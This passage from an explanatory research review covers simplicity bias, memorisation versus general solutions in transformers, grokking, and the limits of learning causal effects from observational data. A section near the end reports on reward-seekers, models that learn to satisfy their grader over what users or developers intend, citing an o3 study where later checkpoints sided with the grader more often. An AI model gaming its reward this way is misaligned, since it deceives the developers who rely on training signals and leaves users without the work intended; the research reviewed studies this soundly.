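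Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proved that a network can ignore a complex feature in this way. In their dataset, each example is a list of d numbers. The first number is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, so a single cut-off separates the classes. The second number is 0 for one class and either 1 or −1 for the other, so separating them takes two cut-offs. Either of these numbers is enough to classify every example correctly, and the rest are random noise.

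The theorem concerns a network with one hidden layer of k units and small random starting weights. Given enough examples (at least on the order of d²), gradient descent very probably reaches almost zero error on new data, in a number of steps that does not grow with d. At that point, the weights on the first number are close to 2/√k in size. The weights on the second have hardly changed and are smaller by a factor of roughly √d, so the network classifies by the first number alone. The second number averages zero in both classes, so the gradient for its weights is almost zero at the start. By the time the second number could become useful, the weights on the first have already brought the loss close to zero.

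Experiments showed the same pattern in larger networks. Shah and colleagues trained networks on examples with one simple feature and 49 complex ones that each needed four cut-offs. Shuffling all the complex features between test examples did not affect the networks' answers, while shuffling the simple one reduced their accuracy to chance. Without the simple feature in the data, the same networks learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy. In another test, the researchers put handwritten zeros above photographs of cars and ones above photographs of trucks. Four standard image networks relied only on the digits, although one of them could tell the vehicles apart with 95.4% accuracy when it could not use the digits.

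The bias can also make networks ignore more reliable features. Shah and colleagues changed the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature still allowed 100%. The networks still used only the simple feature, and they scored about 94 to 95% on new examples. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, presumably because they had memorised many of the cases in which the simple feature failed. A network can therefore reach a low training loss by combining a shortcut with memorisation, even when a perfect rule fits the same data.

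Earlier proofs of simplicity bias mostly assumed that one flat boundary could separate the classes. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, removed this assumption for networks with one hidden layer and very small starting weights. They proved that early in training, hidden units either align with a few directions in the data or stay too small to have much effect on the output. A network with thousands of units therefore behaves like one with only a few.

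Tsoy and Konstantinov considered four clusters arranged like the points of a compass, with north and south in one class and east and west in the other, so that no straight line can separate the classes. As training continues, the network keeps four features, one for each cluster, and loses all others. This last step depends on an assumption about how a four-unit network converges, which they checked in simulations. They also trained an image network on pairs of digits and photographs. Between the 64th and the 256th pass through the data, its features became about 8 percentage points worse for recognising the photographs, so longer training can erase part of what a network has learned about a complex feature. This drop did not occur in a variant of the test without regularisation.

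Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2026) extend this account to several architectures, including networks that use attention, as transformers do, in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. In their theory, a function is simple if a few hidden units or attention heads can compute it. Training moves between saddles, bringing more units into use as it goes. A saddle is a point where the slope is zero but the loss could still fall. Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026) found a related effect in deep networks with small starting weights, described in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*. The best route away from the starting point has one dominant direction in the weights of each deeper layer.

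### Evidence that separates the two accounts

If the parameter-space account is a complete explanation, networks should generalise about as well without gradient descent. Researchers test this directly with a method called guess and check, drawing random weights until a setting fits the training data.

The results on untrained networks show that a preference for simple functions can exist before training. Lai and Jin (2025), in *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks*, review two further findings that support this account. The preference in untrained networks depends on the activation function, a fixed function that each hidden unit applies to its input. Several training methods without gradients also reached about the same accuracy on new data as gradient descent.

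Guess and check has given mixed results. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) found that widening networks improved generalisation under gradient descent but made little difference for randomly drawn networks, so gradient descent must contribute to that improvement. The effects of depth came from the architecture instead. Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky (2025), in *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, proved a similar contrast for matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a network. Guess and check generalised less well as width increased, and less well than gradient descent at large widths, but it improved as depth increased.

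The amount of data may explain some of the disagreement. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared the two methods on three architectures and two datasets. The advantage of gradient descent generally shrank as the training set grew. Both accounts therefore seem partly right, with gradient descent contributing less of the bias and the architecture more as the amount of data increases.

These comparisons all measure accuracy on new data from the training distribution, so they don't show which account better explains the choice between a shortcut and a more reliable rule when both fit the data. Running guess and check on pictures like those Scimeca and colleagues used would test that more directly.

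### Can a different architecture change the bias?

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tried to change the bias by changing only the activation function. They replaced ReLU, the usual choice and the one in the hand-built BERT's formula, with a curve defined by about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained new networks with the curve held fixed, then adjusted the curve to improve accuracy on held-out data. The finished curve could then replace ReLU in ordinary training.

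They expected simplicity bias to be a disadvantage in four domains, and the learned curves helped in all of them:

- On 16 datasets of tables with columns such as dates and categories, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees. Learned curves closed the gap, and a version with a separate curve for each column sometimes did better than the trees.
- In regression, where a network has to output a quantity instead of choosing a class, learned curves clearly improved accuracy.
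- On addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock, networks learned about ten times faster. A single curve learned from 22 tasks of this general kind raised average accuracy from 19.9% to 61.5%.
- On collages of a digit and a photograph that both predicted the label, ReLU networks relied on the digits and did no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. One learned curve shifted the networks towards the photographs, and another shifted them towards the digits.

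The improvements came with more complex functions, measured by how much the output rises and falls between training examples. But on ordinary image classification, the learned activation functions gave almost no benefit. Starting from ReLU, the method arrived at a function very close to GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU already in wide use.

These results show that the bias is not a fixed consequence of gradient descent, since the researchers changed it while still training with gradient descent. But their method for avoiding the shortcut needed data that already distinguished it from the right feature, because the curve that favoured photographs came from held-out examples in which only the photograph predicted the label. Even then, with enough training, the networks came to rely mainly on the digits again, as the gradient-dynamics account would predict. This suggests that a better activation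 function can weaken the bias without removing it.

Other researchers have deliberately strengthened the bias towards simple solutions. *SimBa* (2024) presents a reinforcement learning architecture that favours simpler functions so that larger networks become useful.

### Transformers and language models

A follow-up, *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), applied a similar method to small transformers. On eight algorithmic tasks, such as adding numbers and checking whether brackets balance, the modified transformers often learned faster and more reliably. Addition and nested arithmetic took between a third and half of the usual number of training steps. But a transformer optimised for one task rarely kept its advantage on others, and often did worse than a standard one. On children's stories, next-word prediction usually improved by less than one percentage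 point. Standard transformers therefore seem much better suited to language than to exact procedures, although the models tested were tiny compared with commercial ones.

Transformers' bias towards simple solutions can be strong enough to prevent learning. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) uses this bias to construct noisy datasets from which transformers fail to learn the true function. Researchers have not yet settled on the best way to measure the bias in language models. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports that average sensitivity does not fully explain why the outputs of models such as GPT-2 depend on only a small part of the input, and proposes a different measure based on the effects of noise.

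*Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) describes how the bias can affect a language model's reasoning. A model can often predict the next word from a memorised phrase, a familiar sentence pattern or the meaning of the passage. Learning any one of these lowers the loss, even if the model hasn't learned the feature that requires reasoning. The paper proposes training a small model briefly, finding the examples on which its loss stays high, and adding copies or rephrased versions of them to the training data. This leaves the architecture unchanged and doesn't require knowing in advance which feature is the right one. But the loss on an example can also stay high for other reasons, such as a wrong label.

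### When is the shortcut the simpler rule?

Simplicity bias is also the leading explanation for why networks generalise. Networks can memorise random labels, and *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* notes that, in most real settings, some weights fit the training set perfectly but perform arbitrarily badly on new data. Training seldom finds such weights. A preference for simple functions explains this if the patterns in real data tend to be simple. Removing the bias entirely would therefore probably do more harm than good.

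The bias leads to a shortcut only if the shortcut is simpler than the correct rule. Shah and colleagues state this as a hypothesis about real data, and in their own datasets they chose which feature was simple. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, examined both possibilities. In their theory, a network chooses the rule with the lowest total cost in bits,

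L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the description length of the rule p, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule's imperfect predictions cost. With little data, the description length matters most. With a lot of data, the accuracy of the predictions does.

In the ice cream example, if the data record both clothing and weather as yes or no, a rule that uses the weather is no more complicated than one that uses shorts, and it predicts purchases better. Simplicity bias then gives no reason to prefer the shortcut. Now suppose the network has to work out the weather from a photograph, which adds 1,000 bits to the description of the weather rule. Encoding each person's purchase takes about 0.83 bits when predicting from shorts and about 0.72 when predicting from the weather. The weather rule saves roughly 0.105 bits per person, so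 its total description becomes the shorter one after about 9,500 people.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory with handwritten digits that a network had to sort into low and high. In one version, the colour of the digit was a simple but less reliable shortcut. Networks used colour when they had few training examples and switched to the digit's shape when they had more. In another version, each image had a small watermark that predicted the label very well, but only for a network that had memorised a large set of random patterns. Shape was now the simpler feature, and networks used it at medium amounts of data but switched to the watermarks with more, so more data made them less reliable. Across all variations, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

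This is good evidence that a shortcut can be either the simpler or the more complex rule, and that simplicity bias protects against complex shortcuts. It is weaker evidence about description length in general, because the researchers estimated each rule's description length from how many examples a network needed to learn it. The theory therefore predicts what networks learn partly from how easily they learn it. The features were also easy to separate, unlike those in most real data.

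Marty and colleagues also suggest that pretraining on varied data makes complex rules easier to learn, because the network has already learned some of the structure those rules use. If so, a rule that is complex for a new network may be simple for a large language model. Results from small networks trained from scratch would then overstate how strongly training favours the shortcut in a large language model.

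## When does a general solution become the simpler one?

For a single task, a shortcut or a stored answer is often simpler than a procedure that reasons. But when a network has to learn many tasks from a related family at once, each separate rule adds complexity, while a general solution, a single procedure that is correct on every task in the family, has to be learned only once. If the tasks are varied enough, simplicity bias could therefore favour the general solution.

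### Adding up the bits

Marty and colleagues' measure of total cost, description length plus the bits lost to imperfect predictions, gives a way to calculate when this happens.

Suppose there are K training tasks. A memorising solution stores a separate rule for each task, which takes s bits per task. A general solution takes g bits, however many tasks there are. But it usually predicts the training examples slightly less well, because it allows for tasks that never come up in training, and this costs d bits on each of N examples. The general solution has the lower total cost when

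K × s > g + N × d.

Suppose storing each task takes 40 bits, the general procedure takes 2,000 bits, and the general procedure predicts each of a million training examples 0.01 bits worse than the stored rules do. The right-hand side is then 2,000 + 10,000 = 12,000 bits, so the general solution takes fewer bits when there are more than 300 tasks. These numbers are only an illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on d. If the general procedure predicted the training examples as well as the stored rules do, the threshold would be 50 tasks.

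Rearranging the formula shows how the result depends on the amount of data. For a given number of tasks, the general solution is cheaper only while N is below (K × s − g) / d:

| Training tasks | Bits needed to store them | Examples at which storing them becomes cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,000 | 0 |
| 100 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| 300 | 12,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 3,800,000 |

With 50 tasks or fewer, the general solution is never the simpler one. With more tasks, it is simpler at first but loses that advantage as the data accumulate. More variety in the tasks delays this reversal but, in this basic version of the formula, never prevents it. The formula only compares how simple the solutions are, and gradient descent may not find the simplest one.

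### Working out a task from the input

The most direct tests of this argument study in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed. Researchers use tasks simple enough that they can calculate what an ideal memorising solution and an ideal general solution would output, then check which one a trained network's outputs resemble.

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) includes a task with urns of coloured balls. A transformer sees the colours of balls drawn from an urn, with each ball put back after the draw, and predicts the next colour. The researchers choose a fixed number of urns at random before training, and every training sequence comes from one of them. A memorising solution works out which training urn the balls probably came from and uses the stored mixture of colours.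 A general solution estimates the mixture from the balls drawn.

Suppose the balls are red or blue and there are only two training urns, one 80% red and the other 20% red. After three red balls and one blue, the memorising solution gives the first urn a probability of 94% and the next ball a 76% chance of being red. The general solution starts by treating all mixtures as equally likely, so it puts the chance of red at (3 + 1) / (4 + 2), or 67%. If the balls did come from the first urn, the memorising solution's prediction is closer to the true chance of 80%.

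Suppose the balls come from a new urn that is 60% red, and 60 of the first 100 are red. The general solution gives the next ball a 60% chance of being red. The memorising solution gives it 80%, because the 80% urn fits the sequence far better than the only other urn it has stored. So memorising does better on the training tasks, especially with little evidence, but can be badly wrong on new ones.

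Raventós and colleagues (2023) found in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* that the number of training tasks can determine whether a transformer memorises those tasks or learns a general solution. Each task was a hidden linear rule, and the network saw pairs of inputs and noisy outputs. Transformers trained on few rules behaved as if they had memorised the rules and averaged them, giving more weight to those that fit the examples. Above a threshold number of rules, they behaved much more like ridge regression, a statistical method that estimates the rule from the examples alone, and they did well on new rules.

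Wurgaft and colleagues reproduced this effect with urns, linear rules and a classification task. For a fixed length of training, networks trained on few tasks resembled the memorising solution, and networks trained on many tasks resembled the general one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks resembled the general solution at first and the memorising one later. Researchers call this transient generalisation, and we would expect it from the table above.

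### Loss against complexity

That a network should learn the general solution at all is a little surprising, since it has a higher loss on the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between loss and complexity. They treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two solutions, which starts with a preference for the simpler one. In their model, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

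γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔC,

where N is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's average loss is, and ΔC is how much more complex it is. The researchers measured complexity by writing each solution as a program, compressing the program and its data, and raising the compressed size to a power β. The network's output is then a weighted average of the two solutions' outputs. At log-odds of zero, each solution has a weight of one half. At log-odds of 2, memorising has 88%.

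Early in training, N is small and the complexity term dominates, so the network's outputs are close to those of the general solution. The evidence from the lower loss accumulates and eventually outweighs the difference in complexity. The formula has the same structure as K × s > g + N × d, except that extra training adds less and less evidence. If α were 0.5, four times as much training would only double the evidence, so doubling the complexity gap would make the general solution last four times as long, other things being equal.

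Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the model's three constants, α, β and γ, to some of the training runs. The model then accounted for 97% of the variation in the transformers' predictions on linear rules, and it did about as well on the other two tasks. It also correctly predicted that the time until memorising takes over grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks. This is strong evidence that such a trade-off governs what small transformers learn. But the researchers chose tasks with only two serious candidates, both known in advance, and fitted the model to the networks' outputs on training tasks, not on new ones.

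Larger networks memorised more. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the transformer's feed-forward layers, it needed more tasks before it generalised, and the fitted value of β fell, meaning a weaker penalty on complexity. If this carries over to language models, large ones may need more variety than small ones to reach a general solution.

### Two thresholds for Markov chains

A real network has to build both solutions during training, whereas the trade-off treats them as available from the start. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) examines how a two-layer transformer builds them. The network was trained on Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten possible states, so a table of 100 probabilities described it completely. The network saw a sequence of up to 256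 states from one of K training chains and had to predict each next state.

A general solution to this task counts which states followed the current state earlier in the sequence. The trained network did this with a circuit called an induction head. The first attention layer gives each position information about the previous state. The second layer finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off the states that came next. The memorising solution used a different circuit, which pools information from the whole sequence into a compact code for the chain and uses this code to retrieve the stored probabilities.

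Almost every network began with a cruder general strategy, predicting each state according to how often it had appeared so far and ignoring the order. What came next depended on the number of chains:

- Below a first threshold, the network went on to memorise the chains and never learned to count transitions.
- Between the two thresholds, it suddenly learned to count transitions, which works on any chain, but later drifted into memorising the training chains.
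- Above the second threshold, it appeared to go on counting transitions indefinitely.

Gibson and colleagues attribute the first threshold to which circuit forms first during training. The induction head took the same number of training steps to appear regardless of the number of chains, presumably because every sequence gives practice in counting transitions. But with more chains, the network sees each one less often, so memorising them should take longer. Below the threshold, the memorising circuit forms first. Comparing only the two finished solutions would not reveal this difference in timing.

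The second threshold seems to come from the memorising circuit's limited capacity. With too many chains, it could no longer encode and retrieve any of them reliably. Between the thresholds, the period of generalisation was roughly proportional to the inverse square of the distance to the second threshold, so halving that distance made the period about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues infer from this that the period becomes infinite at the second threshold.

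Researchers disagree about whether generalisation can be permanent. Raventós and colleagues held that, with enough tasks, more training only brings a network closer to the general solution. Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks slowly drift towards memorising even with many tasks. Their formula does allow the drift to take for ever if there are so many training tasks that the general and memorising solutions give nearly the same outputs, because ΔL is then close to zero. In that case, it also matters little which solution the network has learned.

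### Many tasks, or little data for each?

Most of these experiments keep the total amount of training the same, so adding tasks leaves less data for each one. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, separated the two changes. They trained transformers on biased dice, linear rules and Markov chains. Three major tasks made up 90% of the training data, and a varying number of minor tasks shared the other 10%. As the number of minor tasks grew, the networks changed from memorising to generalising, as in the earlier work. But when the researchers kept the data per minor task fixed, this transition disappeared over the whole range they could test.

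They also made the model up to 16 times wider, which only delayed the transition. They conclude that the amount of data per task drives the transition, rather than the model's capacity. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that capacity limits how much networks can memorise Markov chains, since a network can fail to store a task because it has too little capacity or because it was trained on too little data from that task.

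The description-length formula gives the same result. If each task has n examples, the total N is n × K, and the general solution is cheaper when

K × (s − n × d) > g.

With 40 bits per task and a loss of 0.01 bits per example, storing a task saves as many bits as it uses once the task has 4,000 examples. If every task has more examples than that, the general solution never takes fewer bits in total, however many tasks there are, because each new task is also worth storing. The general solution takes fewer bits with 67 tasks if each has 1,000 examples, but needs more than 2,000 tasks if each has 3,900. So a developer who wants a general solution should spread the training data over more tasks, since adding tasks that each have many examples may not help.

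The same calculation suggests that a network could benefit from learning both solutions. Once it has the general procedure, it also benefits from storing any task with more than 4,000 examples. If a million examples were divided as in Yan and colleagues' experiments, each major task would have about 300,000, and each of 1,000 minor tasks would have about 100. The simplest solution would then be to store the major tasks and use the general procedure for everything else.

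Yan and colleagues found this kind of arrangement in their networks, which represented the major tasks along a few directions in their internal activity and new tasks along a nearly perpendicular set. Deleting the directions for the major tasks removed most or all of the benefit the network got from examples in its input on those tasks, but at most 13% of the benefit on new tasks. Deleting the other set removed 85% to nearly 100% of the benefit on new tasks and at most 4% on the major ones. A network that has a general procedure may therefore still answer familiar problems from memory, so we can learn little about the procedure from its accuracy on them.

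Unlike Wurgaft and colleagues, they found that networks were closer to memorising early in training and, if there were enough tasks, closer to the general solution later. The uneven data may explain this, because storing three tasks takes little capacity and quickly improves predictions on 90% of the training data.

The balance also depends on the architecture. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (Gu, Xu and Zdeborová, 2026) compared two simple attention models on tasks where the answer depends on the input's position along a hidden direction. One model applied a fixed nonlinear transformation before attention, and the other learned one after attention. The second usually reached a low error with less training data. The first could do better on the training tasks when there were few of them and plenty of data, conditions that favour memorising.

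Gu and colleagues also calculated how many examples the input must contain. For inputs with m dimensions, the model with the learned transformation needs a number of examples proportional to m, while the model with the fixed one needs a number proportional to m³ to use cubic patterns. With 20 dimensions, ignoring constant factors, that is 20 examples versus 8,000. Even a network that has learned a general procedure can therefore fail on a new task because its input contains too few examples.

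### Why generalisation can come late

In the experiments described so far, longer training often led from a general solution to a memorising one. In grokking, the reverse happens. A network first fits its training examples perfectly by memorising them but does poorly on new ones, and much later it becomes accurate on those too. Power and colleagues (2022) described this effect in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers on part of a table of arithmetic results and tested them on the rest. For division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as hours do at 12, training accuracy was close to 100% in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the missing entries took nearly a million steps to reach that level.

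*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) attributes this to competition between a memorising circuit, which forms quickly, and a general one, which forms slowly but is more efficient. A more efficient circuit gives the correct answer with the same confidence using smaller weights, so "simpler" here means having a smaller weight norm, not a shorter description. Such training usually includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step and so favours the more efficient circuit. Once the general circuit exists, training can keep the loss low with a smaller weight norm by strengthening that circuit and letting the memorising one shrink.

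Efficiency depends on the number of examples for the same reason that description length depends on the number of tasks. Suppose the memorising circuit needs 2 units of squared weight per training example, and the general circuit needs 1,000 units in total. With 800 examples, memorising needs 1,600 units, so training eventually favours the general circuit. With 300 examples, memorising needs only 600 units, so training does not favour a switch. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had already grokked would go back to memorising if training continued on a small enough part of the data, and observed this in experiments.

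The difference between grokking and transient generalisation depends largely on d, the extra loss per example from using the general solution. In modular arithmetic, the general solution is exactly right on every training example, so d is zero and a memorising solution can never fit the data better. Repeating the same examples during training adds no new evidence and only gives the slower circuit time to form. With urns and Markov chains, knowing which tasks occur in training improves predictions, so d is above zero, and each new batch of sequences adds to the evidence for memorising.

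By this reasoning, a general solution should be more stable on tasks where a correct procedure leaves no uncertainty, such as logical deduction or computing an exact answer from a stated causal model. It should be less stable when the network has to estimate something from limited evidence, because knowing the training tasks then gives it an advantage.

### Tasks that share too little

Variety helps only if one procedure covers the tasks. A thousand phone numbers are a thousand tasks, but no general rule produces them, so a general solution would have to contain the whole list, and g would be as large as K × s. In the urn and Markov chain experiments, by contrast, every task came from the same simple distribution, and a short procedure was nearly ideal for all of them. The tasks in a language model's training data are much less uniform, and nobody knows how large g is for them.

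In a task with a less convenient structure, Yan and colleagues hid the characters of a balanced string of brackets, such as (()()), among random numbers and trained a transformer to predict the sequences. The network's internal activity encoded the entire string of brackets so far, rather than just the number still open, which would be a natural summary. The number of open brackets left 58% to 84% of the variation in that activity unexplained, while the whole string left about 3%. There were 16,796 possible strings, so a large number of possible tasks does not guarantee that a network will represent them compactly.

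A strategy can also carry over to new tasks without being the right procedure. The first strategy in the Markov chain experiments, predicting states by how often they occur, works equally well on familiar and unfamiliar chains, but it ignores the order of the states, which defines a chain. Similarly, CLadder's questions about causes use many different stories and numbers, yet Clarke and colleagues' shortcut of comparing two stated probabilities answers nearly all of them. If a shortcut works on every training task, the network also learns it only once, so adding more tasks of the same kind doesn't make the shortcut more complex relative to the general solution.

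### When the general strategy is not the intended one

Reinforcement learning raises a further difficulty because every training task has a grader that decides which attempts earn a reward. A model could learn to work out what the grader will accept and use this strategy everywhere, instead of learning to solve each kind of problem as the developers intended. Researchers call such a model a reward-seeker.

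*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) gives a mathematical framework for this kind of change. It breaks down the training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. The argument resembles the one about description length, but it depends on how often training reinforces a strategy rather than how many bits it takes to describe the strategy.

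*Physics of RL*, an essay that analyses a simpler model of the same process, shows how this could work. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those that reason about the reward and those that rely on skills specific to that environment. Whichever kind gets more reward becomes more common, and practice in one environment also has some effect in others. Suppose practice at reasoning about the reward has a tenth as much effect in every other environment. With 101 environments, this reasoning gets the benefit of 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 times as much practice as it would with one. If practice at specific skills has only a hundredth as much effect elsewhere, those skills get the benefit of 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2 times as much.

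In this model, even a strategy that is very rare at first can take over if training is varied enough. The result assumes that thinking about the reward makes attempts more successful on average, and that this ability carries over to other environments at least as well as ordinary skills do. The second assumption is open to doubt because, as a reader of the essay pointed out, arithmetic, for example, probably carries over very well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could then strengthen arithmetic or causal reasoning just as much, if they earn at least as much reward. The essay calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes experiments to test them.

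Evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught each one that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions sided with the grader more often. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this result by comparing versions of Olmo 3, an open language model, from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and did not find the effect. Both studies compared models that had received different amounts of reinforcement learning, not more or less varied training, so neither directly tests the prediction about variety.

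Which general strategy a model learns may also depend on which features are most salient. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on one or more tasks in sequence, using over 100 training histories, and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. The agents often pursued unintended goals, and salient features of the environment largely determined how they generalised. As with the networks that classified objects by colour, when several strategies earn the same reward, how easy each is to learn can matter more than the number of tasks.

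## Can training data tell a cause from a correlation?

Forward chaining fitted the logic-puzzle data best, so a better search could in principle find it. But a better search doesn't help when a wrong causal answer fits the data as well as the right one.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Pearl's hierarchy has three levels of query: association, intervention and counterfactual. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) proved in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that complete knowledge at one level almost never settles every question at the levels above. Complete knowledge of associations means knowing the exact probability of every combination of observed values, as if from infinitely many records.

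Observational data never settles every intervention query, because for any structural causal model (SCM), another SCM produces exactly the same observations but gives a different answer to some intervention query. Experimental data does settle every counterfactual query for some SCMs, but the probability of drawing one of them at random is zero. The proof covers SCMs with no causal loops and finitely many variables, each with finitely many possible values.

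One of their examples asks whether a treatment helps patients recover. Two fair coin tosses, U₁ and U₂, stand for everything else about a patient. In model A, U₁ decides who gets the treatment and U₂ decides who recovers, so the treatment has no effect. In model B, doctors treat patients whose two coins match. Patients recover if U₁ is 1, or if U₂ is 1 and they get the treatment. The table shows model B, and each row describes a quarter of the patients.

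| U₁ | U₂ | Treated? | Recovers? | Recovers if everybody is treated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | no | no | yes |
| 1 | 0 | no | yes | yes |
| 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |

In both models, each of the four combinations of treatment and recovery has a probability of 1/4, so the hospital's records look the same. But the probability of recovery under do(treatment) is 1/2 in model A and 3/4 in model B. The difference comes from the patients in the second row, who would recover only with the treatment but never get it.

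A randomised trial would distinguish these two models, but it wouldn't settle every counterfactual. Suppose half of the treated patients recover, as do half of the untreated patients, and the rest die. In model A, a patient who took the treatment and died would have died anyway. A third model predicts the same trial results, but in it the treatment saves half of the patients and kills the other half, so the same patient would have survived without it.

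Passive records can also suggest the opposite of the true effect. In another example from Bareinboim and colleagues, doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the others. But the drug harms patients without the resistance. If everybody took it, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody did. A model that chose treatments by comparing 74% with 32% would prescribe the drug to everyone and reduce overall survival from 44% to 25%.

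### When do the data determine an effect?

Whether an effect is identifiable depends on the stated assumptions as well as the data. Records of clothing and purchases alone don't identify the effect of handing out shorts, but we can calculate a range for it. Half of all people choose to wear shorts, and 74% of those people buy ice cream, so 37% of everyone both wears shorts and buys ice cream. The records don't show what the other half would do in shorts. P(ice cream | do(shorts)) could therefore be anywhere from 0.37, if none of them would buy ice cream, to 0.87, if all of them would. More records of the same kind would not narrow this range.

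Assumptions can narrow the range to a single number. If we also record the weather and assume that it is the only common cause, Pearl's formula gives 0.5. *Causal Inference* (2025), which compares three mathematical frameworks, states that causal conclusions always require assumptions beyond those needed for associations. Using a different mathematical approach, Ibeling and Icard (2021) proved in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* that causal inference without substantive assumptions is possible only for a "meager" set of SCMs, a technical term for a negligibly small set.

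The assumptions don't have to include the whole causal graph. Researchers often assume that two variables are independent only if the graph implies it, and the pattern of independence in the records can then reveal parts of the graph. But it may not reveal which way the arrows point. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with its reverse, Y → Z → X. If each variable copies the one before it with a 10% error rate, the two chains produce identical records, but setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed one.

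### Expressive networks have the same limit

In *The Causal-Neural Connection*, Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) examined whether a large enough neural network, which can approximate any function, would learn the true SCM from observations. They used neural causal models, which have one network for each variable that computes its value from its direct causes and random noise. Like any SCM, a neural causal model can answer intervention queries, in this case by replacing one network with a fixed value.

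They proved that for every SCM with finitely many variables and values, some neural causal model gives the same answers at all three levels, so correct parameters exist. They also proved that the hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost any true SCM, other settings of the weights match the observations perfectly but give wrong answers about interventions. All these settings have the same loss as the correct one, so the loss does not steer gradient descent toward the correct one.

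Xia and colleagues avoid this problem by building a known causal graph into the networks. Their method searches for the highest and lowest values a network can produce for an intervention query while still matching the graph and the data. If the two values agree, the effect is identifiable, and the method returns that value. The method fits the networks by gradient descent but needs the graph as an input.

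### The argument that causal confusion limits scaling

Language models get most of their training by empirical risk minimisation on a fixed collection of text. Some alignment researchers argue that this will leave even very large models causally confused, meaning wrong about which parts of the world affect which others. They also argue that more varied data would not solve the problem. These arguments date from the time of GPT-3, when many people expected more data and larger networks to be enough for general intelligence.

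*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) remarks that empirical risk minimisation would not in general recover the causal mechanism, even if the training data covered every possible intervention on the inputs. This is because the solution it finds depends on how much of the data comes from each environment, meaning a set of conditions that produced some of the data, such as one town or hospital.

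Suppose the ice cream data come in equal parts from the original town, where the sun shines half the time, and from a cloudier town, where it shines a tenth of the time. People in both towns react to the weather the same way.

| | Sunny town | Cloudy town | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of sun | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share of people in shorts | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Chance that a person in shorts buys ice cream | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
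| Chance of a purchase if everybody is given shorts | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |

In the cloudy town, people in shorts are as likely to be out under cloud as in the sun, so their chance of buying is 0.50. A model whose input includes neither the weather nor the town can only average over the two towns, so it outputs 0.68 for anybody in shorts, which is wrong in both. If 90% of the data came from the cloudy town, it would output 0.56. Adding more towns changes the average without making it right for each town. Including data from the town where people will use the model doesn't help if nothing in the input identifies which data those are.

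A model that chooses actions creates situations in which correlations from its training data fail. Its own output can also mislead it. For example, a model trained on doctors' notes learns that antibiotics usually follow signs of an infection. If it writes a prescription and then treats that prescription as evidence about the patient, it may describe an infection that nobody observed. The model should treat its own words as interventions, but the prescriptions in its training data were always observations.

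### Can a model infer the environment?

One reply is that a large network can infer variables that are not recorded in its data. For example, the context around an example often indicates which environment it came from. Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (*Context is Environment*, 2023) trained models to use unlabelled examples from the same environment as context for each prediction. They report that this significantly improved performance in new environments.

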